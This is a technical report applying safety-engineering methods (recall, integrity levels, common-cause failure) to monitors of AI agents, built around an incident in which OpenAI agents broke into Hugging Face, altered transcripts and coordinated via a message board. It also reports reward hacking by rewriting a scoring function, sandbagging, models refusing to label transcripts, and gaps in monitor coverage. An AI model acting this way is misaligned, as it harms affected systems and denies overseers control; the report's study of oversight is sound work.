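Fifteen minutes may also be optimistic. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident from about 1,300 session transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team could not read all this and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for searching more than a million fragments of messages between the agents. At the same price, investigating every alarm in the running example would cost about $300,000 a month, and investigating every session would cost about $300 million.

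Companies can reduce the load on human reviewers by putting more checks between them and the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described a system for its internal traffic with four automated layers before human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside a model as it runs, rather than the text the model produces. If each layer passes on only what it flags as suspicious, the company can run the cheapest check on everything and the expensive ones on a small remainder.

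A second model can greatly reduce the number of alarms that reviewers have to check. Suppose it re-reads the 1,019 flagged sessions, clears 90% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones. The reviewers then get about 118 alarms a month (four a day), 18 of which are real, and one more real session is missed. This calculation assumes that the second model does as well on sessions that got a mixed verdict from the first as on any others, which is doubtful if the two models are similar.

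### How well monitors detect misbehaviour

Hall and Thompson give the clearest figures on the trade-off between recall and false alarms. They asked five models to find the misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in a METR collection of transcripts, which show leading models working on software and research tasks. METR had originally tested two of the five, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other three were newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken while working for real users.

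The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In one case of reward hacking, which every auditor caught, an OpenAI model had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. The gap between the two detection rates is a good reason to require a recall figure for each kind of event, because a company that tested its monitor mostly on reward hacking could report a high average recall and still miss about one in five cases of sandbagging.

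Experimenters typically produced the test cases for the sandbagging result by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning. Real sandbagging might look different and be easier or harder to find.

For the running example, the 5% is a bigger problem than the 80%, because it is fifty times the false-alarm rate assumed above and would produce about 50,000 false alarms a month. Similarly, Hall and Thompson don't consider the models they tested feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but find them extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

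That second use works because the company can correct for the auditor's errors. If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 12.5% of sessions, the true share of bad ones is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. But the method fails for rare events. If the real false-alarm rate were 5.01% instead of 5%, the estimate would be off by more than 130 sessions in a million, over six times the 20 that the company wants to count. The company could use such an auditor to estimate how often its agents cheat on tests, but not how often they steal passwords.

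Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they stayed close to METR's original so that they could compare results. A company would want to check for such refusals before relying on a monitor, since a monitor that refuses to judge a session misses whatever is in it.

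OpenAI's figures from March 2026 come from live traffic, which makes them more realistic but harder to interpret. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the agents' tool use as well as their reasoning. Tarre reports that over five months it reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

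This works out to no more than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, a tenth of the false-alarm rate in the running example. A large company can evidently run a monitor without overwhelming its reviewers. But a monitor may raise few alerts either because it is accurate or because it misses a lot, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic.

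OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence on the monitor's recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The employee reports are a weak check because they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, which is presumably also the easiest for a monitor to find. OpenAI noted that the sabotage test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

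For the layered system it described in October, OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. It makes sense to combine them. Recorded and simulated cases give a recall figure, but only for incidents somebody has already found or thought of. Audits of live traffic could find unfamiliar incidents, but they can easily miss bad sessions when those are rare. If the company in the running example perfectly examined 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions a month, and its monitor had missed all 20 serious sessions, the audit would still find none of them about four times in five.

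Goodfire's work is relevant to the speed and cost of detection as well as to recall. Its researchers looked for a signal inside the models that accompanies reward hacking. They recorded a model's internal activity on simple, made-up code examples and subtracted the average for one set of examples from the average for another, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. The further new activity lies in that direction, the more it resembles cheating. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computers that manufacturers had designed to do well in speed tests rather than to be fast.

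Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that models reading the written reasoning had missed, and that the probes also worked well on data they weren't trained on. A probe can score a session while the model is still working. Goodfire considers a second language model too slow and expensive to do this at scale. Probes have two drawbacks in the running example. They need access to the model's internals, so a company could use them on its own agents or on open models but not on an agent it rents from someone else. A probe that detects cheating on a task may also miss an agent that takes a password because it sincerely believes this is the best way to finish the job.

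### Detection, decision and action against the clock

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. For a barrier to prevent harm,

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

with every time counted from the start of the unauthorised action. A company can meet the condition by speeding up any of the steps or by slowing down the harm, for example by making agents wait before a deletion becomes permanent. It also has to decide what counts as the harm, because this sets the right-hand side.

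The Hugging Face incident gives real values for some of these terms. The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and, according to OpenAI, gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, eight days after the first command and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. Detection alone took many times longer than the harm, so no later response by OpenAI could have met the condition.

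An earlier episode failed at the next step, the response to the alert. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later got out through a different weakness. Recall figures would still count the June alert as a success, because recall measures only detection.

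OpenAI has since set time limits for both steps. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. The two limits add up to about an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt a 13-hour break-in.

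Pausing by default when staff are unsure is sound practice, and it would have changed the outcome in June if the responders had had any doubt. But it depends on having few false alarms. A team that receives a thousand a month and can't quickly dismiss most of them would either pause harmless work all day or start calling alerts false too readily.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been behaving strangely for days. But the test used a known incident, and OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of that incident, so the result is better evidence of how the monitoring would handle a similar incident than a different one.

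### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

OpenAI's March system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. This is quick for a short session, but if an agent steals a password ten minutes into a three-hour task, the remaining 170 minutes also count towards the time to detect. The alert may then arrive 3 hours and 20 minutes after the theft, before any person has looked at it. A review after the session still helps the company cancel the password, repair the damage and correct the agent's instructions, but it cannot stop a deletion.

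The time to harm doesn't matter when a monitor checks an action before it runs, because the software holds the action until there is a verdict. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called auto-review in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then either asks the user or blocks it. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face sessions that OpenAI tested. Whether that is enough depends on which actions it flags, because flagging an early one could end the whole attempt, while catching nine later ones might only slow it down.

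The drawback of intervening during a session is that a false alarm interrupts the user's work. When the review happens after the session, a false alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes and the user usually never hears of it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity in sensitive domains and can intervene while the model is running. The cyber safeguards on the largest version block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also interfere with harmless users' work, and OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

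Blocking also changes the unit for counting false alarms from sessions to actions. Suppose a session contains 50 actions and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, independently. Nearly 5% of harmless sessions, or about 49,000 a month, would then have at least one false block. To keep false blocks to 0.1% of sessions, the monitor could wrongly block only about one action in 50,000. A monitor with a quoted false-alarm rate of 0.1% may therefore be good or unusable, depending on whether the rate is per session or per action.

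Most companies would probably want a mixture. Auto-review checks only the actions that need elevated permissions, which reduces cost and interruptions. The same approach suits the running example, where an agent might run hundreds of harmless commands on a test copy of the software for every one that touches a live system.

### Functionality requirements for the running example

The requirements below assume that anyone who obtains a customer-system password would need at least 30 minutes to do lasting damage with it, but that a single command on a live system can do so immediately.

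| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Events | An agent uses a password, permission or system that its task did not give it, or deletes, changes or copies out live customer data without an instruction |
| Recall | The monitor flags at least 95% of the serious sessions it sees, for each kind of event separately |
| False alarms | The monitor flags at most 0.1% of harmless sessions, counting each session once |
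| Commands on live systems | No command runs until the monitor has cleared it; the verdict takes at most 10 seconds |
| All other actions | The software holds the session within 2 minutes of the unauthorised action |
| Decision | The reviewer decides within 15 minutes of the hold; until then the session stays held |
| Containment | The security engineer ends all the session's processes and cancels any exposed password within 10 minutes of the decision |
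| Whole chain | The company stops at least 90% of serious sessions before they cause lasting damage |

For a password theft, the three time limits add up to 27 minutes, which leaves a margin of three minutes. The 90% for the whole chain means reviewers may wrongly release about one real alarm in 20, if containment always works. Even then, about two serious sessions a month would get through, or 24 a year. If any of them could be the most serious incident, the company needs other barriers behind this one.

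The company is more likely to break the reviewer's time limit than any other. If a single reviewer gets a thousand alarms a month and spends 15 minutes on each, about one in three alarms will arrive while the reviewer is busy and miss its deadline. The company could put a second reviewer on each shift, or add a second model that clears most of the false alarms first. The second model is cheaper, but at 95% it would use up the whole allowance for missed sessions, leaving none for reviewers' mistakes.

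## Integrity: whether the monitor is in place when needed

The 95% recall requirement covers only the sessions that the monitor checks. If an agent steals a password in a part of the company where nobody installed the monitor, or during an hour when the monitor has crashed, the company fails to catch the theft but the recall figure stays the same. Integrity covers these cases because it means that a barrier is in place and intact whenever needed.

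### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers usually express integrity as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed. A shutdown valve on a platform may stand open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it gets stuck, nobody notices until the crew tests it or a leak occurs. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often such faults arise and how long they stay hidden.

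Suppose valves of one type stick once in 50 years on average, and the crew tests each valve once a year and repairs it at once. A valve can stick at any point in the year, so on average it has been stuck for six months when the test reveals it. This gives

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2

which is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. Testing every six months would halve it. The formula is an approximation for devices that rarely fail between tests, and it assumes that the test finds every fault.

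IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, divides these probabilities into four bands, one for each safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | Fails once in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Fails once in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
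| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Fails once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

With yearly tests, the valve is on the border between the first two bands. Six-monthly tests would put it inside the second.

### Worn parts and faulty designs

The valve formula describes random hardware failure, in which a sound part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. IEC 61508 distinguishes this from systematic failure, which results from a mistake in the specification, design, installation or operation. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever the same conditions return, and replacing the part with an identical one doesn't remove it.

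Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. If the shutdown logic mishandles a certain combination of signals, it has done so since it was installed. Programmers can look for such mistakes by checking the code against a specification, but this is much harder for a trained model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, describes current AI applications as generally lacking a specification of expected behaviour and reaching decisions by an opaque process. A company can inspect every parameter in its monitor without finding the mistake that makes the monitor miss a stolen password.

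Frequent testing therefore makes the valve more reliable but not the model itself. A monitor that misses one kind of theft on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday. The tendency to miss that kind of case is part of the model, even though a language model can give different verdicts on the same session, which looks like random failure.

The software around the model behaves more like the valve. A process that feeds sessions to the monitor can crash, or its login can expire. If this happens once every 100 days and goes unnoticed until an engineer's daily check, the monitor is out of action 0.5% of the time on average. An automatic hourly check would cut that to about 0.02% without any improvement to the model.

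### Coverage, uptime and recall

To catch a serious session, the monitor has to receive it, be running at the time and recognise what is wrong. The chance of all this is coverage × uptime × recall. If the company in the running example has 98% coverage, 99.5% uptime and 95% recall, the result is

0.98 × 0.995 × 0.95 = 0.926

The probability of failure on demand is therefore about 7%, compared with 5% when calculated from recall alone. Over a year with 240 serious sessions, the monitor misses about 18 instead of 12. About five of the 18 never reach the monitor, one occurs while it is down, and it misclassifies the other 12.

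If reviewers wrongly release one real alarm in 20, the company stops at most 88% of serious sessions, so the whole chain falls short of the 90% the company promised.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure describes serious sessions. Companies can easily measure what share of all sessions the monitor covers, but the uncovered sessions may be unusually risky. If the uncovered 2% of sessions contained 20% of the serious ones, the monitor would catch only 76% of serious sessions, a failure probability of 24%.

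Unmonitored work tends to be unusual work. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's March 2026 figure that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. An engineer who builds a special setup for an agent may also have given it special access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes two outside testers' examination of the system as it stood in July, which covered a broader range of traffic. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the testers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of one large part of that traffic was eligible for monitoring. The two figures count different traffic, so both could be right. A coverage requirement therefore has to define which traffic it is a percentage of.

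### Why 7% does not earn an integrity level

A company could not call its monitor a SIL 1 system on the basis of a 7% failure probability, even though 7% is inside the SIL 1 band. The bands in the table apply to barriers that face no more than one demand a year, and this monitor faces 20 a month. For more frequent demands, IEC 61508 defines the bands by dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The monitor misses a serious session about once every three weeks, which is about 200 times the SIL 1 limit.

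A monitor with a far better figure would not qualify for an integrity level on that figure alone either, because the calculated probability covers only random hardware failure. To control systematic failure, IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how a company specifies, designs, checks and changes the system. These requirements become stricter at each level, and a supplier must meet them however good its test results are.

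The extra requirements exist because very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control to argue that moving from everyday reliability to the level these systems need takes different methods of development and justification, not just more effort. For trained models, they write, developers have to rely on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which deliver "very low confidence".

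They suggest putting a highly assured guard around a component that nobody can fully check. This works when checking a result is simpler than producing it. An AI monitor is only partly such a guard, because it is also a trained model that nobody can fully check. But the software that holds a session, and the rule that no command runs on a live system without a verdict, are simple enough for ordinary safety engineering. A company could develop those parts to IEC 61508 and make a more modest claim for the model.

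### What a test without misses can support

A claim about a monitor needs one number for how well the monitor performs and another for how confident the company is in that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in 20.

Suppose the monitor misses a share p of bad sessions. The chance that it misses none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. For large n, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

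| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To claim that the monitor misses no more than one bad session in a thousand, the company needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total. The company can't wait for real cases to accumulate, because at 20 a month, 3,000 would take twelve and a half years.

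The 95% recall requirement needs fewer tests, since 60 would support it if the monitor missed none. But a monitor with a true recall of 98% would miss at least one of the 60, and so fail, about 70% of the time. A larger test is less likely to fail a monitor that meets the requirement. With 300 cases, the company can allow up to eight misses and still have 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. The monitor with 98% recall would then pass about 85% of the time.

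### Tests written by people, demands made by a model

All these numbers are valid only if the tests resemble a random sample of the demands the barrier will face. This is a fairly safe assumption for a shutdown valve, because the test signal is the same as the emergency signal. It is less safe for an AI monitor, because people write most of the tests but an agent produces the demands. Before the summer of 2026, few people would have thought to write a test about agents that coordinate through an improvised message board, as OpenAI's agents did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

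Even a large test can give little assurance if it leaves a small share of serious sessions unrepresented. Suppose the company's 3,000 tests represent 90% of the serious sessions that will occur, and the monitor passes them all. The tests provide no information about the other 10% of sessions, so the monitor could miss all of them. The highest plausible overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10%, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would hardly change it.

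The history of aviation suggests that this gap will cause problems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its specification; the failures came from earlier steps, such as identifying hazards and setting safety requirements. In the fatal crashes linked to the Boeing 737's MCAS software, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. A monitor could similarly pass every test for the listed events and fail on an event nobody listed.

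The number of tests can also be misleading. If testers write 30 scenarios and have a language model reword each one a hundred times, the 3,000 resulting files are not independent tests, because a monitor that misunderstands a scenario is likely to miss most of its versions. Even if the monitor catches every file, the result supports a claim closer to one miss in ten than one in a thousand. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined after the Hugging Face incident would have the same weakness if used as a test set, since they all come from one series of events.

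Letting agents produce the cases could narrow the gap. The company could run its current agents on a copy of the live systems, give them difficult tasks, leave passwords within reach, and keep the sessions in which an agent takes a password. These cases would contain routes that people hadn't thought of. They would be slow to collect, and an agent might behave differently if it recognised the copy. The company would also need new cases for each new agent, because a different model may misbehave differently.

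ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the first. For the second they have to find additional methods, and for the third no adequate set of methods is known. A monitor based on a large language model doesn't belong in the first class, because nobody can check its behaviour against a full specification. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements.

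In nuclear power, Adelard notes that testing can achieve only so much when a system is a black box without a complete specification. It recommends looking at the whole system around the AI, including its operators, and considers this approach for cases where people can accept or accommodate uncertainty about the AI's reliability. It mostly leaves out models that keep learning during use, because it is probably infeasible to show that every possible change is safe. A company that regularly retrains its monitor has a milder version of this problem, because its test results apply to the previous version.

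AI developers accept part of this too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as a goal. OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### The monitoring that was not running

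The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is an example of a missing barrier. OpenAI says that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, but as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that monitoring was not running, so its recall made no difference.

OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that it deliberately ran the evaluation without the classifiers that normally stop models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks actions, since blocking could lower the models' scores, but not to go without a monitor that only alerts staff, because an alert need not affect the score.

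Offshore companies also switch off barriers on purpose. A welding crew may disable a nearby flame detector so that sparks don't shut down production, and post someone with a fire extinguisher until the detector is back on. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) includes logging and controlling such overrides among the routine tasks of barrier management, along with compensating measures for any impaired barrier.

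In OpenAI's case, the main remaining protection was the isolated test environment, and there were signs that it was not fully isolated. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees told executives months before the incident that new models were not being appropriately monitored during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. Norway's Section 5 would have required OpenAI to compensate for the weakened barriers. By these accounts, some staff knew about the weaknesses, but the company did not compensate enough.

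The missing monitoring left OpenAI unaware of its own part in the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the incident. According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany said it had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies that nobody had tried the monitoring. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs.

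Henry is right that the incident can't show how much a running monitor would have caught. Küsters' distinction is also good, and it limits what OpenAI can claim, because staff would still have had to act on the alert, and the agents had altered parts of some transcripts. But the incident doesn't support his wider conclusion, because a monitor that is switched off provides no evidence about running monitors.

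The incident counts in full as an integrity failure because a demand occurred and the barrier was not there. A company calculating the probability of failure on demand can't exclude it on the grounds that the monitor "would have worked". Average coverage can easily obscure such a gap. If the company in the running example left one evaluation of 1,300 sessions unmonitored, it could still report 99.87% coverage for the month.

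### Integrity requirements for the running example

The company needs to recover the two percentage points it lost in the whole chain. It could raise the monitor's recall from 95% to a little over 97%, or raise coverage and uptime to 99.9% each. The second option is probably easier, because it mostly involves finding forgotten setups and checking more often that the monitor is running. If the uncovered sessions are no riskier than the rest, the monitor would then catch 94.8% of serious sessions, and the whole chain would stop just over 90% of them.

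The company should measure coverage against the records of the computers that run the agents, because the monitor's own log can't include sessions that never reached it. The company also has to decide what agents do when the monitor is down. Engineers often design shutdown valves to close when they lose power. Similarly, the software would pause any agent that has no working monitor. If the monitor is up 99.9% of the time, this would delay about 1,000 sessions a month.

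| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor receives at least 99.9% of all agent sessions, including tests and evaluations, and every session that can reach a live system or the internet |
| Uptime | The monitor is running and returning verdicts at least 99.9% of the time; an automatic check confirms this every hour |
| Loss of the monitor | No command runs on a live system without a verdict; the software pauses all other sessions within 2 minutes of detecting that the monitor is down |
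| Overrides | A named manager approves any session that runs without the monitor or another safeguard, for at most 24 hours, and records what replaces it |
| Failure on demand | The monitor fails to catch at most 5.2% of serious sessions, counting gaps in coverage and downtime as failures |
| Evidence | For each kind of event, the monitor misses at most 8 of 300 separately devised cases; the company repeats the test when it changes the monitor or the agents' model |

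The 5.2% is a calculated figure, and its weakest input is how well the 300 cases represent what the agents will really do. The override requirement doesn't depend on that estimate. An auditor can check the requirement by comparing the list of sessions that ran without the monitor with the list of approvals.

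## Independence and the mathematics of shared failure

Even if the monitor in the running example meets all its requirements, about two serious sessions a month get past it or its reviewers. A second barrier is the natural remedy. How much it helps depends partly on its miss rate, but often more on whether it misses the same sessions as the first.

"Independent" has two meanings here. Havtil uses it for barriers that no single fault or incident can disable together, which an engineer can check by tracing cables, power supplies and software. In statistics, two barriers fail independently if

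P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Two barriers are statistically independent if learning that the first missed a session gives no more reason to expect the second to miss it. This condition is harder to meet than Havtil's requirement, which two barriers satisfy if they have no part in common. Such barriers can still miss the same sessions because those sessions are hard to judge.

Several other properties make independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

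| Property | Meaning | Example | Shared failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | More than one means of doing the same job | Two copies of one monitor | Both copies miss mostly the same sessions |
| Diversity | The means differ in design or method | Monitors from two developers | Both find the same sessions hard |
| Physical separation | One local event cannot reach both | Monitors in two data centres | Both receive the same faulty update |
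| Organisational independence | Different people build or run them | A second team writes the second monitor | Both teams work from the same incomplete list of events |

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) criticises the "profligate" use of the word "independence" in this field. It distinguishes between differences in how people develop two programs, differences in the programs themselves, and differences in when the programs fail. A safety calculation needs a measure of the third. Evidence of the first two makes differences in failure more plausible but does not quantify them.

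### One protection layer or two

Process safety engineers often use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough barriers. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply this by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand. Because the multiplication assumes independence, a layer counts only if it can stop the accident by itself, does not depend on whatever started the accident or on another layer in the calculation, and can be audited.

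Suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, an operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm 10% of the time, and the automatic shutdown fails 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. But if the control fails because its level sensor sticks, and the alarm reads the same sensor, the fault that starts the overflow also keeps the alarm from sounding. The engineers must then leave the alarm out of the calculation, which gives one overflow in 1,000 years.

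This is a reason to build protection as a separate system. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a dedicated safety system at ATLAS, a large particle detector at CERN, that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the system that normally controls it.

In the running example, the monitor, the software that holds sessions, the reviewer and the security engineer form one layer. The reviewer reads only what the monitor flags and so cannot catch what the monitor misses. An instruction telling the agent to ask before using a new password is not a second layer either, since whatever leads the agent to take the password may also lead it to ignore the instruction. A better candidate for a second layer is a detector on the customer systems that locks an account after an unusual login.

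The detector must also be able to act alone. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of these could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still treated it as working, so the warning computer ignored the alarm.

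Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. An AI developer could easily make the same choice by locking an account only when the monitor and the login detector agree. A session would then get through if either missed it. If the monitor misses 5% of serious sessions and the detector independently misses 10%, the company would miss 14.5%, compared with 5% using the monitor alone. The rest of this section assumes that either barrier can stop a session by itself.

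### The beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more protections fail. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on such failures, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. Engineers look for similarities that could let one cause disable more than one protection, such as the same design, installation crew, maintenance routine or surroundings.

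The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting both components. If each of two similar barriers fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose two shutdown valves on the same pipe each have a 1% probability of failure on demand. If they were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of demands. With a beta of 5%, the result is 0.05% + 0.009%, or about 0.06%, six times as high. Shared causes account for most of these joint failures even though they produce only one in 20 of each valve's failures.

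IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating beta, on which engineers score the plant's defences against shared causes of failure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides beta factors and checklists for particular types of equipment, based on operational experience. Norwegian research using about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities found higher beta values than many data sources give. AI developers have no comparable record for monitors, so any beta they chose would be largely a guess.

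The same reasoning works for two unlike barriers, although one beta no longer fits both. If the monitor misses 5% of serious sessions and the login detector misses 10%, independence would give a joint miss rate of 0.5%, or about one of the 240 serious sessions in a year. Now suppose that both barriers rely on the same logging service, and that 2% of serious sessions run on machines whose records never reach it. These sessions get past both. The monitor misses another 3% for reasons of its own and the detector another 8%, so the joint miss rate is about

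2% + 3% × 8% = 2.2%

That is more than four times the independent figure, and amounts to about five sessions a year. Halving the detector's own misses from 8% to 4% would reduce the joint rate only to 2.1%, whereas halving the shared 2% would reduce it to 1.2%, so the company should repair the logging before improving either detector.

### Hard cases without a shared cause

The beta factor describes barriers with a shared cause of failure. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) show that programs can fail together even without such a cause. Engineers had hoped that versions of the same program would fail independently if separate teams wrote them without talking to each other.

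Eckhardt and Lee imagine the whole population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of the resulting programs that would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty function. Now choose two programs at random. On any particular input they do fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure in use is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

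P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average, and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is zero if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. When difficulty varies, programs from separate teams therefore fail together at a higher rate than the product of their failure rates.

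The same formula applies to two separately developed monitors. Suppose 90% of serious sessions are easy, and a monitor misses one of these with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and it misses one of these with probability 0.41. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%

Multiplying 5% by 5% gives 0.25%. The true joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%

Once the first monitor has missed a session, the chance that the session is a hard one rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that the second monitor also misses it rises almost sevenfold, from 5% to 34%.

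Adding more monitors of the same quality helps much less than independence would predict.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with hard cases | Sessions missed per year, with hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 12 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.69% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.28% | 0.7 |

The second monitor is still worth having because it prevents eight misses a year. But nearly all the sessions that remain after it are hard ones, and each new monitor misses 41% of those.

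Even when average miss rates are low, failures can coincide far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average. Two of them fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the product of their rates, because all the failures fall within the same 1% of inputs. Testing can also miss this effect. A company whose test set contained only easy sessions would measure a 1% miss rate for each monitor and might claim 0.01% for the pair, when the pair's true miss rate was 1.7%.

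Researchers can estimate the difficulty function if they have enough programs. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) measured it on more than six thousand versions written to one specification. A company with two monitors has too few to do this and can only count how often both miss the same case.

### Barriers with different weaknesses

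Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the developers to use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the pair is then less likely to fail together than two independent programs.

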